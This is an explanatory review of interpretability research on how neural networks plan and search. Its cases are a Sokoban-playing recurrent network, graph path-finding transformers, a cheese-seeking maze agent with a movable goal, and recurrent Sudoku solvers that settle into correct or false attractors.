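The DRC's regular structure makes its weights easier to read than those of most networks. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers per square. A channel is one of these numbers across the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. Kernels, which are small grids of weights, set how much a channel's activity on one square changes another channel on that square and its neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board, so a pattern in a kernel acts as a rule for every square.

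### Channels that hold the plan

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and could label 75 of them. Twenty represent box pushes. Each has a direction, and strong activity on a square means the player will push a box from that square in that direction. Ten channels do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mainly mark targets, eight pass the next move to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

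Some path channels cover about the next 10 moves, while others cover moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away, so two plans can share a square. Suppose the player will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active there, and the "right" activity keeps the short-term "down" channel off. After the first push, this suppression ends and the second push passes from the long-term "down" channel to the short-term one.

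### How a route grows

For example, a box is on square 1 of a row numbered from left to right, and the target is on square 6. The player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5, so the "right" channel should become active on those five squares.

The process starts in the encoder, which first receives the picture. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its weight matrices together to see how each object in the picture affects each channel. In the "right" channel, a box activates squares ahead of it and a target activates squares to its left. In the example, this might start the route at squares 1 and 5.

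Plan extension kernels then lengthen the two segments. A push to the right from square 1 leaves the box on square 2, so the forward kernel lets "right" activity on square 1 raise "right" activity on square 2. The backward kernel lets "right" activity on square 5 raise "right" activity on square 4. After one more update, the segments meet at square 3. Other kernels handle turns by linking channels for different directions, so that "right" on square 3 can raise "down" on square 4. These kernels have smaller weights than those for going straight, so a route tends to turn only where it cannot continue straight.

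These kernels are part of a transition model because they encode how each push changes a box's position. On their own, they would extend routes past targets and into walls. The encoder and the channels that mark objects prevent this by adding negative contributions on those squares.

### Pruning a dead end

The same kernels can also remove a route. A positive weight multiplied by a negative activation gives a negative result, so when a chain of arrows runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the chain and erases it.

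The researchers followed this on a 20-by-20 board. A chain growing backward from the target reached a fork and went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at the next corner and hit a wall. Negative activity then travelled back from the wall and weakened the straight branch at the fork, which let the other branch become active. That branch met the chain growing from the box, and the plan was correct by the tenth move. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the chain did not retreat, and the network produced a plan that ran through the wall.

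This serves the same purpose as backtracking in a depth-first search, but without a list of forks to return to. The rejected branch can become active again as soon as its rival weakens. An earlier, small maze-solving network seems to use a related method. According to *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, negative values spread from the dead ends back to the nearest junction, so the network can rule out a corridor without first planning a route into it. However, that account comes from watching the network's output change, not from reading its weights.

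### Two routes on one board

The researchers built a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, down then right or right then down, to see how the network chooses between them. The network runs three ticks per move.

By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activity on the box's square. Over the next six ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the segments and the turn kernels extend them around corners, until they reach the target or an obstacle. On the box's square, "down" already dominates by the sixth tick, and "right" has faded.

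The weights between the short-term box channels explain this outcome. On average, each direction has a positive connection to itself and negative connections to the other directions on the same square, which produces winner-take-all competition. The way the network combines its inputs sharpens the contest. A channel's new activity is roughly

h = o × tanh(μ + i × j)

where μ is a constant, i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. The network computes i, j and o from the board and from earlier activity. Strong inhibition from a rival direction can push j close to 0, which shuts off the new input i almost completely. On this board the tie goes to "down" because its connection to itself is stronger than that of "right".

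When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents two routes at once and that particular weights select between them.

The competition appeared early in training. Over the first 10 million moves, the weights between directions were close to zero and, if anything, mildly excitatory. By 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training, the inhibitory pattern was complete, and after that the weights mostly just grew.

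### Tests on the whole network

To test whether the mechanism found on a few hand-built boards also matters in ordinary play, the researchers disrupted whole groups of channels on medium-difficulty levels. They set the channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the board and the remaining channels. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the first group is larger, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Plans stored in the path channels clearly matter, but the network could still solve many levels without them, presumably by rebuilding enough of the plan before each move.

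They also edited activations to make the player move in a different direction and compared the results with those of edits based on the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024.

| Edited activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that send the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and player | 88.1% |
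| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for the player | 20.7% |

*Share of cases in which the edit produced an alternative move, from Taufeeque and colleagues.*

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output. For boxes, the path channels did only slightly better than the probes, and the margins of error overlap. They did clearly better for the player's own route. The researchers think the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along a probe's direction also changed activity that does not steer the player. The score for the player's path channels is probably an underestimate, because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude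 cases where it was.

The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. On much larger boards, activity fades as a route lengthens, and the plan stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the recurrent kernels, which include the plan extension kernels, by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, instead of at most 15 by 15, and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 by 40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changes chaotically.

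A simplified calculation shows why small changes in the factor matter. If each square passed on 80% of its activity, only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54%. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so activity would grow with distance, even on wrong routes that the network should prune.

Four more independently trained DRCs developed similar channels and plan extension kernels, and most also showed the inhibitory pattern. The evidence for these networks is thinner than for the main one. An automatic method labelled the channels by checking which ones predict future moves, and the researchers then looked at averages over many kernels, which can make a mechanism look tidier than it is. Even in the main network, most individual kernels for downward pushes do not match the idealised pattern, although many are the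 same pattern shifted or widened by a square or two.

### The case for search

On the two-route board, the network represents two candidates, extends them using a partial transition model and keeps one. On the board with the dead end, it drops a candidate because a wall blocks it. These are most of the components of search. Bush and colleagues had inferred a similar two-ended process from decoded plans alone.

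The new findings also changed the minds of Taufeeque and colleagues, who in 2024 had doubted that the DRC searches. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the conference slides for the newer paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They say inhibition between directions selects the plan, and they call the network a mesa-optimiser. They are more careful in the paper's abstract, where they describe a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model".

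Stored heuristics explain the findings less well. A network that relied on memorised board patterns would need new rules for new layouts, but the DRC applies the same kernels to every square. With slightly stronger weights, it also applies them to boards 16 times the area of those in training. It has built-in preferences, such as going straight and choosing "down" over "right", but it still constructs routes, and the preferences influence which one it chooses.

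### The case for settling

Each step in this mechanism also belongs to a settling process, in which activity spreads between compatible pushes, incompatible pushes suppress each other, and the pattern stabilises. The forward and backward kernels give neighbouring squares positive connections in both directions, which resembles the symmetric weights in Hopfield's networks. Hopfield's proof does not apply, because the DRC multiplies its inputs together and updates all squares at once. The researchers describe plans as stabilising, but did not look for fixed points or measure how the state responds to small disturbances.

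Settling also offers a natural explanation for the failures on large boards. In a network that spreads activity along corridors, the activity can fade before it reaches the end of a long one if the connections are too weak, and the state may never settle if they are too strong. A conventional search does not fail to follow a corridor just because it is long.

The mechanism may explain what happened when Bush and colleagues changed the walls in the middle of a level. A new wall introduces negative activity that can erase the planned route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes kept its old plan. An established route reinforces itself and suppresses other directions where the routes divide, so a new route starts at a disadvantage. But Bush and colleagues studied a different copy of the DRC, and nobody has traced these cases through its weights.

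As with the distance numbers in the maze, both accounts can be true, because the network could search by settling into an attractor. Whether it does depends mostly on whether it evaluates routes through the competition between them.

### Does the activity measure value?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path-channel activity resembles a Q function. In reinforcement learning, a Q function estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. A path channel also assigns a number to an action (a push in some direction) in a situation (a box on some square). Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, and the extension kernels carry both along a route to the squares where the network chooses a direction. The competition then favours the direction with more activity.

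The player loses 0.1 points per move, so a true Q function would give a route a value one point lower if it needed ten more moves. The researchers found no such penalty in the path channels, so the analogy with a Q function fails here. Activity does fade along very long routes on oversized boards, but this stops the network from finding those routes at all. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route takes fewer updates to connect and so gains an early lead over the longer one.

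The researchers used this to make the longer route win. They wrote partly finished routes into the network's starting state, with the longer one on the left. When each route lacked two squares, both connected, but the left route arrived with stronger activity and suppressed the shorter one. When the left route lacked three squares and the right lacked two, the right route won.

This does not rule out search. Breadth-first search has no explicit cost either, and planting a half-finished route in its memory could mislead it too. But unlike breadth-first search, the DRC does not guarantee that the first route to connect is a shortest one. Straight stretches produce more activity than turns, and some directions have stronger connections than others, so the balance between routes can depend on more than their quality. The DRC evaluates routes in a limited sense, by whether they connect and how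 quickly and strongly they do so. This evaluation is enough for the broad definition of search, but it is only a crude proxy for the reward the network was trained to earn.

### Gains over decoding, and gaps that remain

Reading the channels directly shows both directions on the box's square before one becomes dominant, whereas a probe would show only the stronger one. Studying the weights also suggests experiments that decoding would not, such as removing the connections between two directions or reversing the sign of activity at a wall. The weights are the same for every board, so an explanation based on them can apply to boards that researchers did not study.

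Getting from decoded concepts to an algorithm is difficult. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of those results. They usually found suitable concepts to probe, but had more trouble with interventions and deeper explanations, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Bush and colleagues noticed this by decoding, so probes can reveal it when applied to the right levels. In the weights, it appears as separate forward and backward kernels.

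Large parts of the network remain unexplained. The network sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves moves. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say what determines when it switches. They also saw its choice of route change for no apparent reason when they slightly altered an obstacle's shape or moved the player by one square.

The mechanism also doesn't obviously explain two of the most search-like changes that Bush and colleagues observed. In one, the network dropped a plan to push two boxes onto the same target, and in the other it gave up a corridor route that would have blocked the player. Competition between directions on a single square can't detect either problem by itself, so some other part of the network must supply that information. Nobody has yet found that part in the weights.

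## The algorithms of path-finding networks

The Sokoban player grows routes from both ends and lets them compete. Researchers have found quite different methods in other path-finding networks, and some of these methods never compare routes at all. A small graph is enough to show the differences. Two branches leave the start, S:

S → A → B → C
S → D → E → G

G is the goal and C is a dead end, so the correct first move is to D.

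### Working backward from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on random trees with 16 nodes. The network received a shuffled list of the tree's edges, the goal (always a leaf, meaning a node with no children) and the root. It had to write out the path from root to goal, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

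On short paths, the network works backward from the goal. In the example, the only edge into G comes from E, the only edge into E comes from D, and the only edge into D comes from S, where the path starts. The next node after S is therefore D. The first layer attaches each edge's source to its target and copies the goal to the position where the network will produce its answer. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads into the latest node and copies the node at the other end, so layer 2 adds E at that position, layer 3 adds D and layer 4 adds S. Six layers can follow five edges backward this way.

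To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. In the layer 3 test, for example, both trees had the same node two edges above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should make no difference. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. The swap gives better evidence than a successful probe because it tests what the later layers use.

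Backward chaining on a tree involves no choices. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that going forward is harder because several edges can leave a node, while only one leads into it. The network works backward, so it doesn't need to search, and its answer doesn't depend on A, B or C.

To find longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose tokens carry no useful information, such as commas. Later layers join pieces that overlap. When the researchers overwrote these positions, performance fell substantially on paths longer than five edges but was unaffected on paths of up to four. This part of the algorithm is closer to search because some of the stored pieces may be irrelevant, although the network selects a piece because it connects with another,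 not because it scores well.

The last two layers add a rule that favours children that are not leaves. This helps when the goal is several edges away, because no path continues past a leaf. It would not help in the example, since neither A nor D is a leaf. One network can therefore combine a general algorithm with a heuristic for cases the algorithm cannot handle. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, which describes a project on maze-solving transformers, accordingly places some of its hypotheses on a continuum between search and heuristics.

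### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Working backward is no longer enough when several edges can lead into the same node. Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs of this kind, without cycles, to give the next node on a path to the goal. They concluded that each node's activations store the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. In an idealised version, the example would go like this:

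| Stage | Reachable from S | Reachable from A | Reachable from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the edges | S, A, D | A, B | D, E |
| After one merge | S, A, B, D, E | A, B, C | D, E, **G** |
| After two merges | all seven nodes | A, B, C | D, E, **G** |

The sets first cover one edge, then two, then up to four, so their reach can double with every layer. After one merge, D's set contains the goal and A's does not, which is enough to choose D.

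The researchers reconstructed the algorithm by changing one entry at a time in the attention layers and keeping the entries that affected the answer. They then altered the input to find which nodes each entry depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges ran along the route from start to goal. The method explained almost all examples in the trained networks but not in an untrained one. This check follows only the successful route, so it is weaker evidence that the network also stores complete sets for dead ends such as A's branch. Whether it stores those sets matters most for deciding whether the network searches.

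The trained networks merged less efficiently than the table, often combining smaller sets than the largest available. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer.

Training data also made a large difference. In ordinary random graphs, one or two steps of look-ahead are usually enough to choose the next step, and a network trained on them did badly when the task required five. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set that included every distance equally often and removed the usual shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on it was almost perfect. But as the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the networks bigger did not clearly help.

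### Moving by distance on a learned map

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. The first layer places each edge in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph are also close together. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges touching the current node and others to edges touching the goal. The researchers propose that the network moves along whichever edge at the current node is nearest, in that space, to an edge at the goal. They found no sign of the layer-by-layer methods above.

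If we join C to G in the example and ignore the arrows, G is three moves from S through D and four through A. The seven edges form a ring, and their ideal positions are evenly spaced around a circle. The network has to compare the edges at S (SA and SD) with the edges at G (EG and CG). SD and EG are two places apart, and the other three pairs are three places apart. On a circle of radius 1, these distances are 1.56 and 1.95, so the network moves to D. The same comparison then takes it from D to E and from E to G.

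The ideal positions come from a matrix with one row and one column for each edge. It has 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) when edges i and j share a node, where dᵢ is the number of edges that touch edge i. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so they can serve as coordinates. In the network with four attention heads, distances between the learned positions had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between the ideal positions.

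Cohen and colleagues also programmed the proposed algorithm directly. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of cases, compared with 99.42% for the network, but two different methods can have similar accuracy. The algorithm needed only one coordinate for about 80% of the graphs and more for the rest. The paper reports how many each graph needed for success, so the score may depend on choosing the number of coordinates after seeing which number worked. The researchers did not test whether moving an edge's learned position changed the network's choice accordingly, so the evidence for this algorithm is weaker than the evidence for backward chaining.

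If the account is right, the network compares only the edges at its current node, scoring each with an estimate read from the map. It represents no future moves, so this is at most a search one move deep.

### When training data teach a shortcut

Research on a related task, deciding whether any path connects two nodes, explains the difficulty with ordinary random graphs more exactly. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this task whenever the graph's diameter is at most 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two connected nodes.

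The 3 comes from how attention combines information. Suppose each node has a list of all nodes within d edges. Attention can match two nodes whose lists share a member, then copy one node's list to the other. The shared member is within d edges of both nodes, so the two nodes are at most 2d apart, and the copied list extends the reach by another d, to 3d. In matrix form, if A marks which nodes are neighbours, one layer turns A into A³ and the next turns A³ into A⁹. In the original two-branch graph without arrows, C and G are six edges apart, so connecting them takes two layers.

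The limit affects which method the network learns during training. If a graph is connected but too wide for the network, the algorithm gives the wrong answer for distant pairs of nodes. The network can still lower its error by learning the rule that nodes with many neighbours are usually connected. Ye and colleagues prove that training graphs within the limit favour the algorithm, while a training set with a large share of graphs beyond it favours the rule.

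They saw the consequences in a standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same type, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though each chain is only nine edges long, within the limit of 3² = 9. It also failed on graphs made of two separate groups in which every node was linked to all others in its group, because every node there has many neighbours and the rule wrongly connects the groups. When they removed graphs with a diameter above nine from the training data, the network learned to handle the chains and improved on the groups.

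However, easier training data are not always better. A simplified one-layer network can cover distances of up to three edges, but it did not learn to cover three when its training graphs had diameters of at most two. Including a small share of graphs beyond the three-edge limit did no harm.

The proof that no L-layer network can go further assumes non-negative weights, and the analysis of training also assumes that the network treats all node labels alike. Even the correct algorithm determines only whether a path exists and does not represent a route.

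### Depth-first search in written steps

A network that writes out its steps can use a more familiar algorithm, depth-first search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how two layers can carry it out, with each visited node added to the text. The first layer records which node came before each token. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every child of the current node and cancels the score of any child already in the text. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one, and otherwise goes back.

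If it tries A first in the original graph, it writes:

S A B C B A S D E G

C has no children, so the search moves to B, which has a lower score. When the search returns to S, the text already contains A, so it moves to D.

One layer could do this too, but it would need much more capacity, which Ma and Sojoudi measure as the number of heads times the width of the activations times the bits of precision. On graphs with N nodes and many edges, the capacity needed grows at least as fast as N² with one layer, but two layers need only about N log N.

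With more layers, the network can look ahead before each move. A network with k layers (k ≥ 3) can check whether a child is on a path that reaches the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) moves. Three layers give two moves, which is too few in the example. Four layers give three, so the network could go straight to D and write S D E G. The check gives only a yes or no, so if several children pass, the network may not choose the one with the shortest route.

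Ma and Sojoudi constructed the weights for these deeper networks by hand. Their proof that training can find the algorithm covers only two layers and relies on strong assumptions. The first layer and the second layer's output weights are fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the matrices that control attention in the second layer, from a specially chosen starting point, using one graph pattern with its labels shuffled. Under these conditions, the network learns rules that also work on unseen graphs. In experiments with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations. Training can therefore produce depth-first search, but the results are little evidence of how often ordinary training does.

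Saparov and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary training. They also trained networks to continue depth-first traces, and three layers were enough at every graph size they tried. Larger graphs were still harder to learn, and the extra computation needed to train bigger models outweighed their advantage.

In written search, the text holds the list of visited nodes, and each pass through the layers only has to choose the next node. Frontier models also rely on written steps for mazes. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images and GPT-5.4 solved 91%. The models converted each picture into a text grid, then listed possible paths step by step, often using thousands of tokens. They stopped when a path was too long to list within their token limit. These models can clearly search in text, but their scores do not measure whether they can also search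 within a single pass.

### A maze agent with a movable goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of a maze agent, examined the agent's goal rather than its route-finding. The agent was an existing network of 15 convolutional layers that controls a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

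The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked at these grids for mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with values from other mazes. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the replacement changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, with some influence from other features.

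Next, they edited the goal directly by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The mouse ignored some edited goals, particularly those far from its usual path to the corner.

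These experiments show that the network has a representation of a goal that researchers can move, but not how the network finds a path to that goal. After an edit, it could produce the right turns by searching, filling dead ends or using stored heuristics. The mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two squares and the network does not need to compare routes to the same goal.

Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict whether the network chose the cheese or the corner, even after they accounted for the number of steps. This is slight evidence against a search that compares path lengths, since such a search would have little reason to depend on straight-line distance. The dependence would make more sense if the network used a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

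Later work has revealed more about goals than about routes. In another network trained on the same mazes, *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) found that probes could detect cheese at a chosen square almost perfectly at nearly every main stage. Because the information is so widespread, finding it at one stage does not show where the network uses it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that has no specialised goal channels but could still be redirected completely by adding the same amount to every number in one channel.

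*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies 298 maze agents trained to seek objects of particular colours and shapes. In new mazes, the agents chose between pairs of objects. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict, for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. An agent can thus have consistent preferences among goals whether or not it searches for a path to them.

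Successful navigation does not establish search either. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes a recurrent agent for mazes with changing obstacles and infers that it plans, because simple heuristics would not reach the goal quickly. This reasoning counts against the simplest heuristics, but the agent could still be using any of several algorithms.

### What each algorithm represents

| Algorithm | Rejected alternatives | Order of exploration | Backtracking | Cost of a path |
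|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | None on short paths | From the goal, one edge per layer | No | No |
| Path merging | Probably, as sets of reachable nodes | From many nodes at once | No | No |
| Embedding distance | Other edges at the current node | One move at a time | No | Estimated distance |
| Written depth-first search | Failed branches, in the text | One branch at a time | Yes | No |

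Depth-first search written out as text is the clearest case of search, because the text shows each branch that the network tries and abandons. Path merging also counts as search if the network really stores sets for the branches it does not choose. Backward chaining on short paths does not count as search, although it solves the task reliably and generalises to new trees.

Backtracking is a poor test for search, because a network that explores all branches at once doesn't need to backtrack. An internal map is not enough to show search either. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) found that maze-solving transformers represent which squares connect and that these representations affect their output, but any of the four algorithms could use such a map.

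Only the embedding method uses any measure of distance, which it estimates without adding up the steps of a route. Networks can learn to add up these steps. *MINAR* (2026) cites a proof that a suitably designed graph neural network, in which nodes repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, will learn the Bellman-Ford algorithm. This algorithm updates each node's distance using its neighbours' distances and the lengths of the connecting edges. If every edge has length 1, this is the same update that filled the table of distances for the open and blocked mazes, where search and settling were two descriptions of one process. Unlike the transformers above, recurrent maze solvers can settle in the strict sense, and some end in a repeating cycle instead of at a fixed point.

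## The basins of recurrent puzzle solvers

The simplest way to learn where a recurrent network comes to rest is to run it for a long time. But this finds only attractors, and only those whose basins contain the chosen starting states. Sussillo and Barak's method also finds fixed points that the network would move away from. They measured the size of one update,

q(z) = ½ ‖F(z, x) − z‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and used an optimiser to look for states that make q as small as possible. They began from states that the network visits in normal use, since the fixed points near those states are the ones most likely to matter. A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. If q has a minimum slightly above zero, the state moves slowly there but does not stop. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian then show whether a fixed point is stable.

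In their two-number system, for example, the updates carry a state at (0.1, 0.1) to the attractor that means "right", but minimising q from the same state leads to the saddle at (0, 0).

Studies of larger puzzle solvers often track only the length of the update, ‖F(z, x) − z‖, called the residual. A residual close to zero shows that the state has almost stopped moving, but not that the fixed point is stable or that the answer is correct.

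### HRM, TRM and Sudoku-Extreme

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a recurrent network with 27 million parameters and two latent states. A low-level module updates one state at every step, and a high-level module updates the other at every second step. After each segment of four low-level steps, the network keeps the high-level state, resets the low-level one, and either halts or starts another segment, up to a limit of 16. Every segment uses the same weights, so researchers can treat one segment as the update F.

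The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters and updates its two states with a single two-layer network. *Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced TRM, decodes both states for one Sudoku puzzle. One matches the solution in almost every cell, and the other is a jumble of repeated digits, so in this example TRM holds one readable candidate answer along with other information that makes no sense as a grid.

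Both networks are best known for their results on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. A Sudoku solver fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the usual set-up, which has 1,000 training puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies, and 422,786 test puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. HRM solves 55% of the test puzzles. Reported results for TRM range from about 75% to 87%, and some of this spread may be due to differences in when training stopped. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, TRM's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower at the end of training than at its peak.

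### Sudden solutions and false attractors

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's latent state from segment to segment. Averaged over all test puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as if each segment improved the answer a little. But on a single puzzle, the error drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero.

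A two-dimensional projection of the states shows four kinds of trajectory. Some reach the solution within a few segments, and others linger near one point before jumping to the solution. Among the failures, some wander or oscillate without settling, while others converge to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

For one of the puzzles where the state lingers, Ren and Liu started the network from many states around two fixed points, one correct and one false. States closer to the correct point reached the solution in one or two segments. States closer to the false point stayed near it for long and varying times, sometimes for the whole run. A clear boundary separated these two groups of starting states.

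Ren and Liu call both points attractors. Strictly speaking, a state inside an attractor's basin cannot leave without a disturbance, and HRM adds no noise. A false point where the state lingers and then leaves is therefore not an attractor, though it may be a saddle or a region of slow movement. The only false points that fit the definition are those where a run converges to a wrong answer and stays there.

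Stricter evidence exists for much smaller networks. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studies recurrent networks trained on 4 by 4 Sudoku. Computer-assisted proofs show that, in 51 cases, an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer disappears when the researchers adjust the input far enough. In ten cases, however, the network went on to a different wrong answer after the false attractor was removed.

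### What makes a wrong answer stable?

Ren and Liu suspected that false attractors are grids that break few rules. To measure this, they counted conflicts:

E = Σ over rows, columns and boxes, Σ over digits, max(0, count − 1)

Here "count" is how often a digit appears in a row, column or box. A legal grid has E = 0. Changing a single 7 to a 5 in a solved grid puts two 5s in each of that cell's row, column and box, so E = 3.

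A grid can have few conflicts and still be wrong in many cells, because the wrong digits may be consistent with one another. Correcting one of them would create new conflicts with its neighbours. Hopfield and Tank's network got stuck at a poor tour for the same reason. In Ren and Liu's example, the false point was a shallow local minimum of E. Along a straight line from it to the correct point, E rose slightly and then fell to zero.

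The network never receives this score, so a low E at a false attractor suggests that the weights have learned something like it. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E. Any network that produces nearly legal grids will tend to stop at grids with few conflicts, whatever method it uses.

Some evidence suggests that the network contains the necessary information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes linear probes that read rule violations from HRM's latent state, but cautions that this does not show that HRM uses the probes' directions in its computation.

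### Failure with one empty cell

HRM sometimes fails on puzzles that are nearly solved. Ren and Liu took completed grids and emptied one row or a single cell. HRM kept a correct answer stable on these puzzles only about 75% of the time. In other cases it found the answer early and then changed it, and occasionally it never found the answer, even with only one cell empty. The network can also overwrite the digits given in the puzzle, because the architecture does not protect them.

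The failure conflicts with an assumption behind HRM's training. To save computation, HRM learns from each segment separately instead of tracing errors back through the whole run. The justification for this shortcut assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is correct. Ren and Liu argue that the network has little chance to learn this stability because it trains only on very hard puzzles. When they added easier copies of the puzzles, with some of the missing digits filled in, the instability on simple puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

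These failures are evidence against the idea that HRM has learned a general procedure for checking and filling cells, because such a procedure would solve a nearly complete grid more easily than an almost empty one. A network whose basins formed around hard puzzles could well lack a stable state for an unfamiliar easy one. But a learned search could also fail on inputs unlike those in training, so these failures do not rule out search.

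### The case for "guessing"

If the network tends to stop at the first fixed point it meets, giving it several different starts should help. Adding noise directly to HRM's latent state did not help consistently, so Ren and Liu varied the input and the network instead. They relabelled the digits, for example by swapping the 1s and 4s, and undid the relabelling in the answer. This gives HRM a different input but keeps the logic of the puzzle intact. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. In both cases, they took a majority vote among the runs that halted.

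| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and relabelling | 85.4% |
| Easier puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| Easier puzzles and saved versions | 79.3% |
| Easier puzzles and relabelling | 78.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

*Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, from Ren and Liu.*

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Most segments make no visible progress, the final jump takes only one or two segments, and extra attempts help a great deal. They think someone who worked through a problem deliberately would gain much less from trying again.

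The lack of visible progress is weak evidence against search. A depth-first search can also spend most of its time on the consequences of one bad early choice. Its grid would look wrong until shortly after the search reversed that choice. The error measures how close the current grid is to the solution, not how many alternatives the network has ruled out.

The benefit of extra attempts also doesn't distinguish guessing from search, because local search with random restarts benefits in the same way. The size of the benefit is more informative. If every attempt had an independent 55% chance of success on every puzzle, at least one of nine attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Voting over nine relabelled versions of each puzzle raised accuracy only to 73.2%. Voting may have missed some correct answers, but the gap suggests that HRM's success depends heavily on the puzzle, not just on chance.

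The word "guessing" describes the choice of basin well. On this account, HRM usually goes to the fixed point closest to its starting state and does not compare it with any other. This is settling in the sense used here, and the shape of the basins encodes a large amount of Sudoku knowledge.

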